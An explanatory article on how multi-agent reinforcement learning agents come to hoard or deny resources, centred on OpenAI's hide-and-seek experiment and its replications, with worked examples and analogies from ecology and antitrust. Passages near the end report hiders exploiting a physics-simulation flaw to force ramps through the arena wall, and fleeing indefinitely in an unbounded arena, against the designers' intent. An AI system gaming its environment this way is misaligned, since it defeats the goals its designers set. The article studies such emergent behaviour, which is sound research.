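# Resource hoarding and denial by learning agents in multi-agent games

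## How agents learn by playing against each other

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. Each agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The shared world is usually a game, and many of these games contain resources such as food, tools or territory. Since about 2017, researchers have repeatedly seen agents keep rivals from getting these resources, often in games that neither reward nor penalise this directly.

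*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a well-known paper from OpenAI, describes a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers can move. The hiders have no use for the ramps, since they spend the rest of the game in a shelter of boxes, but a seeker could climb one and jump in. Each hider scores +1 for every time step in which all hiders are out of sight and −1 for every step in which a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers score the opposite. The only other score is a penalty for straying far outside the arena. The hiders therefore learn to control the ramps even though no agent is rewarded for touching or locking an object, and none has a built-in procedure for looking ahead.

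### Observation, policy and return

At each time step, an agent receives an observation, such as the positions of the objects in view or the pixels of a screen. Its policy is the learned function that turns what it observes, and sometimes what it remembers, into its next action. The reward is the agent's score at each step. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the total reward over time as large as possible. An episode is one complete run of the game, which lasts 240 steps in hide-and-seek.

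"Over time" needs a precise meaning, because a reward now and a reward later may not count equally. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition. The return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over everything that chance and the other players might do.

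A made-up three-step game shows how the discount factor $\gamma$ can determine whether driving away a rival is worthwhile. Two agents stand by a patch of apples, each worth 1. If the first agent eats at once, it gets one apple and its rival clears the rest, so its rewards are 1, 0, 0 and its return is 1. If it spends the first step driving the rival away, its rewards are 0, 1, 1. The return from driving the rival away is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 when $\gamma = 0.9$, which is better than eating at once, but 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 when $\gamma = 0.5$, which is worse. The two choices have equal returns when $\gamma$ is about 0.62.

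Murphy's rule of thumb is that a discount factor of $1 - 1/T$ suits an agent expected to last about $T$ steps. Baker and colleagues used 0.998, which corresponds to about 500 steps, or twice the length of their episodes. At that setting, a reward on the last step of an episode counts for about 62 per cent as much as the same reward on the first step.

### How training strengthens an action

Most agents in this field learn in one of two ways, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls value-based methods and policy optimization methods. Value-based methods estimate how good states or actions are and derive a policy from those estimates, while policy optimization methods represent the policy directly and adjust it.

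The best-known value-based method is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and chooses its best-valued actions from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket compares the old estimate with a newer one, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available in $s'$. If the newer estimate is higher, the old one is raised. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes takes a random one so that it keeps trying new things.

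In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network, to produce the estimates. The network took in the last four frames of an Atari video game and output one value for each joystick action. Separate networks with the same design and settings learned seven games, beating all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. But a network that had learned one game could not play another well (*Learning to Play*, 2026), because training had fitted its responses to the first game.

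The hide-and-seek agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which belongs to the other family. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) describe a policy network that gives each possible action a probability, and a "critic" that predicts the return from each situation. After the agent has played for a while, the algorithm compares the results with the critic's predictions. It then makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and those that did worse less probable.

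A few lucky games could push such a policy too far, so PPO limits the change. At a typical setting, there is no gain from raising an action's probability beyond 1.2 times its previous value in one update. An action with a 10 per cent chance thus gets no further push after reaching 12 per cent until the agent has played more. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. PPO remains a reference point for newer methods, such as the one in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Language Models* (2026).

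Neither Q-learning nor PPO includes a test of why a reward came. Both strengthen actions that tended to come before reward.

### Credit for actions that pay later

This creates a difficulty, called the credit assignment problem, for actions like locking a ramp, whose benefit comes much later. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a task in which an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door that the key opens. Most methods use closeness in time as a rough guide to credit, so they can strengthen whatever the agent did just before the reward, even if it contributed nothing. The value of an early action also depends on later ones. A key is useless if the agent walks past the door, and locking a ramp does little for hiders who then stay in the open.

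Q-learning handles delayed rewards by passing value backwards, one step at a time. Suppose an agent locks a gate, waits, and then eats an apple worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and full corrections ($\alpha = 1$). After the first run, only eating has a value, which is 1. On the second run, waiting leads to a situation with a known value of 1, so waiting gets 0.9. On the third run, locking gets 0.81, although no reward has directly followed it. Real training needs many more runs because it uses much smaller corrections and far longer chains.

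In PPO the critic does the same job. The algorithm scores an action by adding up the surprises that followed it:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V$ is the critic's prediction, each $\delta$ measures how much better or worse one step turned out than predicted, and $\lambda$ is a second number between 0 and 1 that gives later $\delta$s less weight. Hide-and-seek shows why the critic is needed. The first 96 steps of an episode are a preparation phase with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.998$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a $\delta$ that comes 96 steps after an action counts towards that action's credit at only about 0.6 per cent of its size. But once the critic has learned that games with locked ramps tend to go well for the hiders, its prediction rises when they lock a ramp, and the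 action gets credit immediately.

One experiment gives some support to this reading. During training, the critic received information about the whole arena, including whatever the walls hid from the agents. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agents could see, training with the same amount of computation never reached ramp locking. This result is only suggestive, because a critic with more information probably helps with every other part of the game as well.

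### Learning without search

Q-learning and PPO are both model-free. Mnih and colleagues explain that a model-free agent learns directly from samples of play, without estimating how the game works. A model-based agent builds such an estimate or receives the rules from its designers. It can then use this model to plan, which means comparing predicted futures before choosing an action. AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go from the AI company DeepMind, plans by running a tree search before each move, exploring possible continuations of the game and judging where they lead. A program can also use a model only for practice during training and then act without any search.

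The hide-and-seek agents were built without a model of the game or a search procedure. At each step, the network turned the current observation and a memory of earlier ones into probabilities for the next action. No part of its design predicted that a seeker would use a ramp, but training can produce behavior that looks like foresight. Over many millions of episodes, hiders that happened to move or lock a ramp did somewhat better afterwards, and each update made that action slightly more probable. Model-free training compares the outcomes of games already played, whereas a planner compares possible futures before it acts. The result is a learned heuristic, a rule that the agent applies without working out the consequences afresh. The training method alone does not show whether a network can nevertheless come to do something like planning internally.

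### When the opponent learns too

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent playing against copies or past versions of itself. TD-Gammon, a program from the 1990s, learned this way and was the first to compete with human experts at backgammon. One advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as strong as the agent. If the agent has a weakness, its copy can learn to exploit it, which gives the agent a reason to correct the weakness.

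Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, coined "autocurriculum" for the sequence of new problems that competing learners create for each other. In their example, a solitary player places black stones on a board of 19 by 19 points to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board is the same, but the value of each point now depends on what the other player does.

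An autocurriculum does not always make agents better. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy loses to another, so learners can cycle through the same strategies indefinitely. Agents also forget, so a new version may lose to an old one that its predecessors had learned to beat. Designers therefore usually train agents against a varied set of past versions.

How the players' rewards relate also affects whether an agent gains by hurting a rival. In a zero-sum game, such as the one between the two teams in hide-and-seek, one side's gain is always the other's equal loss, so any loss to a rival is a gain. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose, and an agent benefits from a rival's loss only if it leads to something else, such as more food.

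In either kind of game, a resource's value to one agent depends on what the others can do with it. In the ramp example, suppose that the hiders' shelter is otherwise secure and that locking the ramp takes no time. Let $p$ be the share of time steps in which an unlocked ramp lets the seekers see a hider. With the ramp unlocked, a hider's average reward per step is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$. With the ramp locked it is 1, so locking is worth $2p$ per step. Early in training the seekers cannot climb, so $p$ is zero and locking gains the hiders nothing. Once the seekers learn to climb, $p$ rises and locking increases the hiders' reward, even though the hiders have no more use for the ramp themselves than before.

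An agent can learn how its rewards depend on its rival without modeling the rival. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of deep Q-network agents in a general-sum game of collecting apples. Each agent treated the other as part of a changing environment, without reasoning about what it was learning. The rival's behavior still affected the agent's value estimates, because every reward came from a game in which the rival was also playing. An agent could use a beam to remove its rival for a while, which earned no reward and only gave it freer access to the apples afterwards. Agents with a higher discount factor learned to use the beam more readily, in line with the three-step example. But where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even these patient agents did not learn to remove their rivals,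 because doing so would not have gotten them more apples.

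## What counts as hoarding, denial and exclusion

Exclusion means keeping rivals away from a resource while continuing to use it. An agent that drives its rival off an apple patch and then eats the apples is excluding the rival, and it gains from the apples themselves. Denial means making a resource unavailable to a rival, where the benefit comes from the rival's loss. Hiders who lock up a ramp, for example, gain only because the seekers can't use it. Hoarding means acquiring or keeping more of a resource than one's own use of it can justify. A player that piles up more gold than it can spend is hoarding, and may gain nothing from it. The terms can overlap. A player that fences off more land than it could ever farm, and benefits because its rival has none, both hoards and denies.

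These terms must not cover ordinary use, although it also leaves less for others. DeLong and Vasseur (2011), in *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude*, describe a similar distinction in ecology between exploitation competition, in which others reduce the quantity of a resource by consuming or controlling it, and interference competition, in which the resource is still there but other individuals make it harder to reach. An agent that eats an apple competes by exploitation, and one that chases a rival from the tree competes by interference. But interference can be passive, as when foraging animals bump into each other, and the term doesn't specify whether the animal in the way gains anything. Finding out whether an agent gains requires comparing two versions of the game.

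### The absent-rival test

The first comparison replaces the rival with an inactive player, which stands still and takes nothing. If the action no longer benefits the agent, its benefit depended on the rival. We use this test and the surplus test below as working definitions so that we can compare experiments that use different terms.

Let $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ be the expected return to agent $i$ when it follows policy $\pi_i$ and its rival $j$ follows $\pi_j$. Let $\pi_i'$ be the same policy with the action left out and the time spent on something else. The gain from the action is then

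$$G(\pi_j) = V_i(\pi_i, \pi_j) - V_i(\pi_i', \pi_j)$$

Write $\pi_0$ for the inactive player. The benefit came through the rival if $G(\pi_j) > 0$ but $G(\pi_0) \le 0$.

Suppose an agent will receive 5 points at the end of a game for the contents of a store. The agent cannot use a nearby crowbar, but a rival can use it to break in and take 3 points' worth. Locking the crowbar away takes one step, in which the agent could have earned 1 point elsewhere. Against an active rival, the agent ends with 5 points if it locks the crowbar away and 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 if it does not, so locking gains 2 points. Against an inactive rival, it ends with 5 points if it locks the crowbar away and 6 if it does not, so locking loses 1 point.

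Now suppose the agent stands in a field of 6 berries and could pick them all if left alone. An active rival would take half. Guarding the field keeps the rival out but takes time in which the agent could have picked one berry. With an active rival, the agent gets 5 berries by guarding and 3 by sharing. With an inactive player, it gets 5 by guarding and 6 by not guarding. The gains from guarding are again 2 and −1.

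The absent-rival test therefore cannot separate denial from exclusion, but a further change to the game can: making the resource useless to the agent itself. If the agent could not eat berries, it would gain nothing by guarding the field, so guarding it was exclusion. The crowbar was useless to the agent from the start, yet the agent still gained by locking it, so that was denial.

An agent may also attack a rival for reasons unrelated to a resource, for instance because the rival would otherwise strike first. Like denial, such an attack no longer benefits the agent when the other player is inactive. Giving the rival a substitute, such as a second crowbar or an equally good field of its own, helps tell the two apart. Locking the first crowbar then achieves nothing, but hitting an aggressive rival first is as useful as before.

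Abundance of a resource has much the same effect as a substitute, as it did for the apple-gathering agents of Leibo and colleagues. Brown (1964) made this point about birds in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*. Male sage grouse might be physically able to defend a food supply for their young, but food is not scarce in the breeding season, so defending it would take more time and energy than it was worth. Whether defense is worthwhile depends on what Brown called "economic defendability", the balance between what an animal gains from a resource and what it expends to defend it.

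Antitrust lawyers have a test similar to the absent-rival test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, which the department withdrew in May 2009, discusses a "no-economic-sense" test for the conduct of dominant firms. In one common version, conduct passes if it brought the firm any profit beyond what it gained by excluding competitors. The department thought the test sometimes useful but declined to rely on it alone, and its objections also apply to games.

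One objection is that a firm could do tremendous harm to competition and still pass the test because the conduct also earned it a single dollar in some other way. For agents, this is a reason to report the size of $G(\pi_j) - G(\pi_0)$, the part of the gain that came through the rival, along with the yes-or-no result. The department also warned that it may be unclear what the firm would have done otherwise. In the crowbar case, the agent loses 1 point against an inactive player only if we assume it had something better to do. The test also works poorly when excluding others requires almost no sacrifice, because it detects sacrifice. An agent that locks a tool in an idle moment has a $G(\pi_0)$ of about zero, and so does an agent that handles objects at random.

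In trading games, a fairer stand-in for the rival is a partner who buys and sells at the usual price but does not otherwise compete. If the stand-in did nothing, even an ordinary sale would stop being profitable and so be mistaken for denial.

### The surplus test

Hoarding requires a different measure, which compares the stock an agent holds with the most it could use in the time left, allowing for expected losses. Suppose an agent holds 16 apples with 40 steps to go and can eat at most one every 4 steps, or 10 in total. If a quarter of stored apples rot, it needs 10 / 0.75, or about 13.3, to have 10 good ones. Rounding up gives 14, so 2 of the 16 are surplus. Ignoring rot would wrongly give a surplus of 6.

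American law has used a similar standard. The United States Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* (2018), a provision dating from 1950, forbids people to accumulate such materials "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption". It separately forbids accumulating them for resale above the prevailing market price. The surplus test would not count this second kind as hoarding, because it treats a planned sale as a use. Buying up a good to make it scarce could still be denial.

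Counting works for apples, but some reserves are valuable only if something goes wrong. The more general version asks what the last unit adds to the agent's return. If $h$ is the stock and $c$ is the return that the agent gives up to get or keep the last unit, that unit is surplus when

$$\max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_j \mid h) - \max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_j \mid h-1) \le c$$

The maximum reflects what the agent could do with the unit, however badly it plays in practice. The missing unit has to be removed from the game. If it went to the rival, the comparison would mix the value of using the unit with the value of denying it to the rival.

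Suppose a mine in a strategy game has places for 8 workers, and each worker costs 1 ore. A raid will kill at least one worker with probability 0.5 and at least two with probability 0.1, and each spare that can replace a dead worker saves 4 ore. A ninth worker is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 ore, twice its cost, so it is a sensible reserve. A tenth is worth only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 ore, so it is surplus. Buying the ninth worker is insurance and takes nothing away from the rival. The absent-rival test alone would make it look more like denial, because the worker would not be worth its cost against an inactive player, who never raids.

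Surplus does not imply denial either. An agent opens a door with a key and keeps the key because putting it down would take a step worth 1 point. The agent has no further use for the key, so it is surplus, as the locked crowbar was. The rival may need the key for another door and never get through it. But the agent gains its 1 point whether or not the rival is active, so none of the gain comes from the rival's trouble.

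### How the payoffs change the verdict

That conclusion about the key holds only in a general-sum game. Suppose the game is zero-sum and the room behind the other door is worth 4 points to the rival. Keeping the key then gains the agent 1 + 4 = 5 points against an active rival, but still only 1 against an inactive one. Four fifths of the gain comes from the rival's loss, so the same act that was a convenience in the general-sum game is now mostly denial.

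The guarded field example changes in the same way if each player's score is its own berries minus the other's. Sharing gives the agent 3 − 3 = 0 and guarding gives it 5 − 0 = 5. Of the 5 points gained, 2 come from the agent's extra berries and 3 from the berries its rival loses. Guarding would raise the agent's score even if it could not eat berries, so guarding here is both exclusion and denial.

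The difference is clearest when an agent destroys its own goods. Suppose an agent has 4 sacks of grain, each worth 1 point, and its rival is about to seize them. Burning them takes a step that the agent could have used to earn 1 point. In a general-sum game, the agent loses the grain either way, so burning it only loses that point. In a zero-sum game, the rival's gain would be the agent's loss, so burning the grain prevents a 4-point loss in exchange for 1 point. If the other player were inactive, the agent could have eaten the grain, and burning it would lose 5 points in either game. When burning the grain benefits the agent, it is denial without hoarding or exclusion, because nothing remains to keep or use. It could still benefit the agent in a general-sum game if, for example, the hungry rival then gave up its attack.

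Evolutionary biologists have argued over the same distinction. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) call harm selfish if the one who inflicts it benefits on balance, and spiteful if they end up worse off. Some earlier work had treated "super-territories", which are larger than an animal needs, as spite. In the models of Patel and colleagues, super-territories evolve because they reduce competition for the holder's own offspring, so they are selfish. Denial as defined here is also selfish in this sense, while burning the grain for no return would be spite. Training that raises an agent's own reward should tend to remove spite.

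In these models, harming a competitor also becomes less beneficial as the number of players grows. The harm helps all the other competitors, and in a well-mixed population of $N$ individuals the one doing the harm gets only about $1/N$ of that benefit. If the same holds for learning agents, two-player games are about the most favourable setting for denial, and their results may not carry over to games with many players.

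In a general-sum game, denial and exclusion can also leave every player worse off. Suppose both players in the berry field can guard it. If both try, they spend so long fighting that each picks only 1 berry. Each player does better by guarding, whether the other shares (5 berries against 3) or guards (1 against 0). But if both guard, they pick 2 berries in total instead of the 6 they would get by sharing. Leibo and colleagues call such a situation a sequential social dilemma and define it using value functions. They estimate the four payoffs by letting trained policies play each other.

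A firm can also profit at its rivals' expense without driving them out. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes firms that gain by making competitors' production more expensive, for example through a mandatory product standard. Suppose the standard costs a dominant firm 1 dollar per unit and its smaller rivals 3 dollars, and the market price rises by 2 dollars. If sales don't change, the dominant firm earns 1 dollar more per unit, its rivals earn 1 dollar less and buyers pay 2 dollars more. Salop and Scheffman conclude that a strategy that raises costs and prices without raising demand surely lowers total welfare.

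Exclusion can help preserve a resource that grows back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, point out that a sole owner has a reason to leave enough for regrowth, because the owner will also get the future harvest. So an act that counts as hoarding, denial or exclusion is not necessarily harmful overall.

### Effects and intentions

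Both tests compare only returns, so they don't show how the agent chose its action. Locking the crowbar gains 2 points whether the agent foresaw the break-in or training had strengthened a habit of locking crowbars. Until there is evidence about the mechanism, "hoard" and "deny" should describe only effects. Leibo and colleagues similarly class a policy as aggressive by how often it fires its beam. They add that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation.

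Animals that store food before winter may not be planning for it. Chickadees and their relatives store food most heavily in autumn. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* reports that black-capped chickadees store more when the days get shorter, and a bird could respond to day length without any idea of winter. The same paper notes that biologists have written much about what hoarding achieves for these birds and relatively little about the rules they use to decide whether to store an item.

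Even the effect on others is easy to misjudge from who holds a resource. A tree swallow with a spare nest box in its territory seems to be keeping other swallows from breeding. Robertson and Gibbs, in *Superterritoriality in tree swallows*, tested this in the field by placing a model swallow near nesting birds and recording their responses. Birds that could have defended surplus boxes held territories no larger than those of other birds and defended the area around the boxes no more strongly.

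Testing a trained agent against an inactive player can give some evidence about the mechanism behind its behavior. If the agent keeps locking the crowbar, losing 1 point each time, it is applying a learned rule even though the reason the rule once improved its score is gone. If it stops, it may be working out the consequences, or it may have learned a rule that only a moving rival triggers. The invented cases don't settle which mechanism is at work, and neither do many of the real ones, from hide-and-seek and apple gathering to StarCraft II, Dota 2 and simulated markets.

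## Locking tools away in hide-and-seek

In their hide-and-seek experiment, Baker and colleagues placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a square arena with randomly generated walls and rooms, two ramps, and three to nine boxes. An agent could move around, grab and drag a nearby object, or lock an object in place. It acted on its own observations and memory, and could not perceive objects behind it or on the far side of a wall.

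The seekers could not move during the 96-step preparation phase, which took up 40 per cent of the game. In the 144 scoring steps, every member of a team got the same score. A hider that spent the preparation phase dragging a ramp away therefore earned as much as a teammate that built the fort.

Both teams could lock objects, but only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Because the hiders reached every object first, they could put an object out of the seekers' control for the rest of the game with a single action. If the seekers could have unlocked objects the hiders had locked, a locked ramp would only have delayed them.

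### The six stages

The agents began by moving at random. Seekers then learned to chase hiders, and hiders learned to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders started building forts by dragging boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp up to a fort, climb it and jump in. After only about 10 million more games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena, far from where they were going to build, and lock them there.

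Baker and colleagues had expected this to be the last stage, and for some 270 million games nothing new appeared. After about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to use the locked ramps. A lock stops a ramp from moving, but an agent can still climb it. The seekers brought a box to the ramp, climbed up, stepped onto the box and rode it across the arena to the fort. This "box surfing" worked because agents in the simulation could propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too.

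The hiders responded by locking every box they were not going to use, then building the fort. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, this "surf defense" emerged after 458 million games.

### How training came to favor locking a ramp

Locking a ramp earns no immediate reward, since neither team scores during the preparation phase. But by the time the seekers learned to climb ramps, the hiders had spent about 75 million games dragging and locking boxes. The same actions work on ramps, so hiders probably locked one by accident occasionally.

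Once the seekers could climb, a free ramp could greatly reduce the hiders' return, as a rough calculation shows. With the discount factor of 0.998, hiders who stay out of sight for all 144 scoring steps earn a return of about 125, discounted to the first of those steps. If a free ramp lets the seekers see a hider in a fifth of the steps, the average score per step drops from 1 to 0.6, and the return drops to about 75. If one ramp is already locked and a hider locks the other at step 40, the gain of 50 points begins at least 56 steps later, but discounting reduces it only to about 45.

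The hider gets credit as soon as it locks the second ramp, because the critic's prediction at step 40 rises from about 67 with one ramp free to about 112 with both locked. The training algorithm processed each game in windows of 160 steps, which is shorter than a game, and used the critic's prediction to estimate the rewards that came after each window.

Dragging the ramp to the edge gets credit in the same way. Once the critic predicts a high return for a ramp locked far from the fort, it also predicts a fairly high return when a hider is pulling a ramp away from the fort, because a lock usually follows. Hiders need to move the ramp before locking it because seekers could still use a ramp locked right beside the fort to get in.

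The second ramp makes this harder to learn, because locking one ramp achieves little if the seekers can easily fetch the other. A hider that locked a single ramp would have benefited only when the seekers failed to find or move the other one. This may have happened often early on, when the seekers had only just learned to climb.

The order of events suggests that the benefit came through the seekers. Ramps and locks were in the arena from the beginning, but the hiders began consistently moving the ramps away only after the seekers had started to use them. OpenAI also trained agents in the same environment but rewarded them instead for reaching situations they had rarely visited before. These agents moved objects around with no apparent aim and, unlike the hiders, did not concentrate on building shelters. This experiment resembles the absent-rival test but is weaker evidence, because it changed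 the reward as well as removing the contest.

### One known threat and a blanket rule

Both of the hiders' locking tactics are denial, and they also count as hoarding because they leave the hiders in control of objects they have no use for. Locking the two ramps removes a specific threat, since the seekers had used them to get in during earlier games. Locking every unused box is broader, covering up to nine objects, most of which no seeker would have touched in a given game.

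Locking every unused box makes sense because a seeker needs only one free box to surf. Suppose there are six unused boxes and the seekers find and ride each free box in 20 per cent of games, independently of the others. With all six free, they surf in about 74 per cent of games. Locking the first box lowers this by less than 7 points, to about 67 per cent, while locking the last lowers it by 20 points, to zero. Each lock is worth more than the one before, so a team that runs out of time with one box left misses the most valuable lock.

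The hiders' reward kept falling after the surf defense appeared. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the small teams, which often ran out of time to lock all the boxes before the seekers were free to move. Locking boxes may still have helped, since the seekers were still getting better at surfing and hiders who left the boxes alone might have done even worse. The ramp tactic largely avoids the problem of running out of time because there are always two ramps to lock, while the work of locking boxes grows with the number of boxes.

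Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. These increases are far less than double or triple, which may be partly because some arenas had so few boxes that a lone hider could already lock most of them.

The hiders may have been able to prevent surfing by securing fewer objects. The boxes were too tall to climb without a ramp, so seekers needed to reach a ramp before they could surf. In a simpler version of the game, described below, the hiders pulled the ramp into their shelter, which would have prevented surfing without locking any spare boxes. We can't tell whether this would have been quicker in the full arena, where the hiders had two ramps to bring in and had to build the shelter themselves. But training changes a policy in small steps, and locking more boxes extended what the hiders already did, while bringing the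 ramps inside would have meant giving up a habit that still worked against ordinary climbing.

### The conditions behind the result

Baker and colleagues ran the main experiment three times from different random starting points. At the default scale, the agents reached ramp locking after 132.3 million games and 34 hours. At 240 steps per game, that is almost 32 billion steps. The rounded figures for the stages add up to somewhat less, 110 million games.

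Whether the agents learned to lock ramps depended on the batch size, meaning the amount of play that goes into each update. Above a certain size, larger batches shortened the training time without much changing the number of games needed. At the two smallest sizes, the agents never learned ramp locking within the number of games OpenAI allowed. This is likely because a small batch contains very few games in which a hider happens to lock a ramp, so luck in the other games hides the small advantage of locking. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), who later repeated the experiment in *SRL*, give 320,000 steps as an example of the batch size required, which is about 1,300 full games from a single agent's point of view.

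The technology news site VentureBeat reported that enlarging the network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) also made learning 2.2 times as efficient in its use of games.

When Baker and colleagues randomized the arena less, fewer of the six stages appeared, and hiders sometimes settled for running away while holding a box as a shield. An agent that always plays in the same layout can do well with a trick that works only there.

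In one variant, each agent had its own lock that teammates could not open, and learning took considerably longer. Baker and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but locking mistakes early in training may contribute. An agent that locks a box in the wrong place blocks its teammates as well as its rivals, and a teammate can undo the mistake only if the lock is shared.

Ramp locking appeared reliably in one family of varied arenas, with very large batches and a critic with access to the full game state. Learning agents in arenas with ramps will therefore not always discover it.

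### What the designers supplied and what they foresaw

The designers made this tactic much easier to find. They put in the ramps, gave the agents a lock that the other team could not open, and let the hiders move first. The hiders only had to discover how to use the lock.

The hiders also kept ramps from the seekers without locking them. Baker and colleagues built a smaller arena with a single room in one corner, where agents could not lock the ramp, and the hiders pulled it into the room with them before closing off the room. In the larger arena, some hiders found a flaw in the physics simulation that let them force a ramp through the outer wall, beyond the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner of the arena at the right angle. The game penalized agents for straying far outside the arena, but not for putting objects there.

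*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of unexpected results from machine learning, describes this trick and an earlier one. In the first versions of the game, the arena had no outer boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall, then ran backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They always won, so they had nothing to gain from taking tools away. The developers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty. So besides providing the lock, they made denial worth learning by closing off the hiders' escape.

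When Baker and colleagues added food to the arena in another version of the game, some hiders learned to trap the seekers. This denies the seekers more than tools, because a trapped seeker cannot reach anything outside its enclosure.

Quanta Magazine reported that the first four stages, including ramp locking, did not surprise OpenAI's researchers, but that box surfing did. "We were not expecting that to happen," said Bowen Baker, the paper's first author. OpenAI also wrote that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The agents began locking all the boxes in response to surfing, so the team could hardly have planned for that either. According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers wanted creative strategies that a human player might try, not ones that exploited errors in the physics. By that standard, locking a ramp was a success and pushing it through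 the wall was a fault, although both had the same effect on the seekers.

Under the definition used here, ramp locking is an emergent tactic even though the designers expected it, because the reward had no term for ramps and the agents had no demonstrations to copy. Whether such results apply to environments without built-in locks is a broader question, discussed again near the end.

### Have the stages recurred?

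The strongest replication, by Mei and colleagues, used the same environment settings, network design and training settings as the original. It is not fully independent, since Yi Wu worked on both projects. Its agents went through chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp locking in the same order as OpenAI's. When Mei and colleagues used CPUs to run the networks that chose actions, the agents reached ramp locking up to three times faster than OpenAI's had. With GPUs, they reached it up to five times faster.

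The group also trained agents in an arena twice the size, without lengthening the games. The hiders had to search a larger area for the ramps in the same 96 steps, but they still learned to lock them. This took almost twice as long as in the original arena with the same computing resources. Ramp locking is therefore less likely to have depended on one convenient set of distances. Mei and colleagues do not report box surfing or the surf defense, but they measured training time only up to ramp locking, and surfing took OpenAI's agents more than three times as many games. So the replication neither confirms nor contradicts the last two stages.

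The small arena with the corner room has also been used to test faster training methods. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The hiders learned to block the door with the box and lock it in place, and the seeker then learned to push the ramp up to the room and climb in. Ramp use was the third of four stages the study found.

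A less faithful attempt is *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023). Its agents could fly, so its designers left out the ramps and could not test ramp locking. Only chasing and fort building reappeared, and the fort building was not emergent in the sense used here because the designers rewarded the hiders for closing doors and windows. They state that their hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's figure is in games and equals about 6 billion steps. The two games are also too different for the comparison to be very informative.

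Repeating the whole experiment now takes much less computing time. Shacklett et al. (2023) rebuilt hide-and-seek in a simulator called Madrona, which runs thousands of games at once on a single graphics processor. It ran 1.9 million steps per second, compared with about 6,900 for OpenAI's published code on the same machine. At these speeds, simulating the 458 million games that led up to the surf defense would take about 16 hours in Madrona and half a year with the original code. These estimates exclude the time the networks need to choose actions and learn, which would add a good deal. The paper's measurements cover speed, not which tactics agents would learn in the new simulator.

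*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS Lab, is the most recent work to return to the game. Its agents were very different from earlier ones because they used a pretrained AI model that had already learned what ramps and walls are from its training data. One hider prepared the scene, and then one seeker took its turn. Each saw only images from its own position and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, the agents reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote down lessons for the next round, but the model itself did not change.

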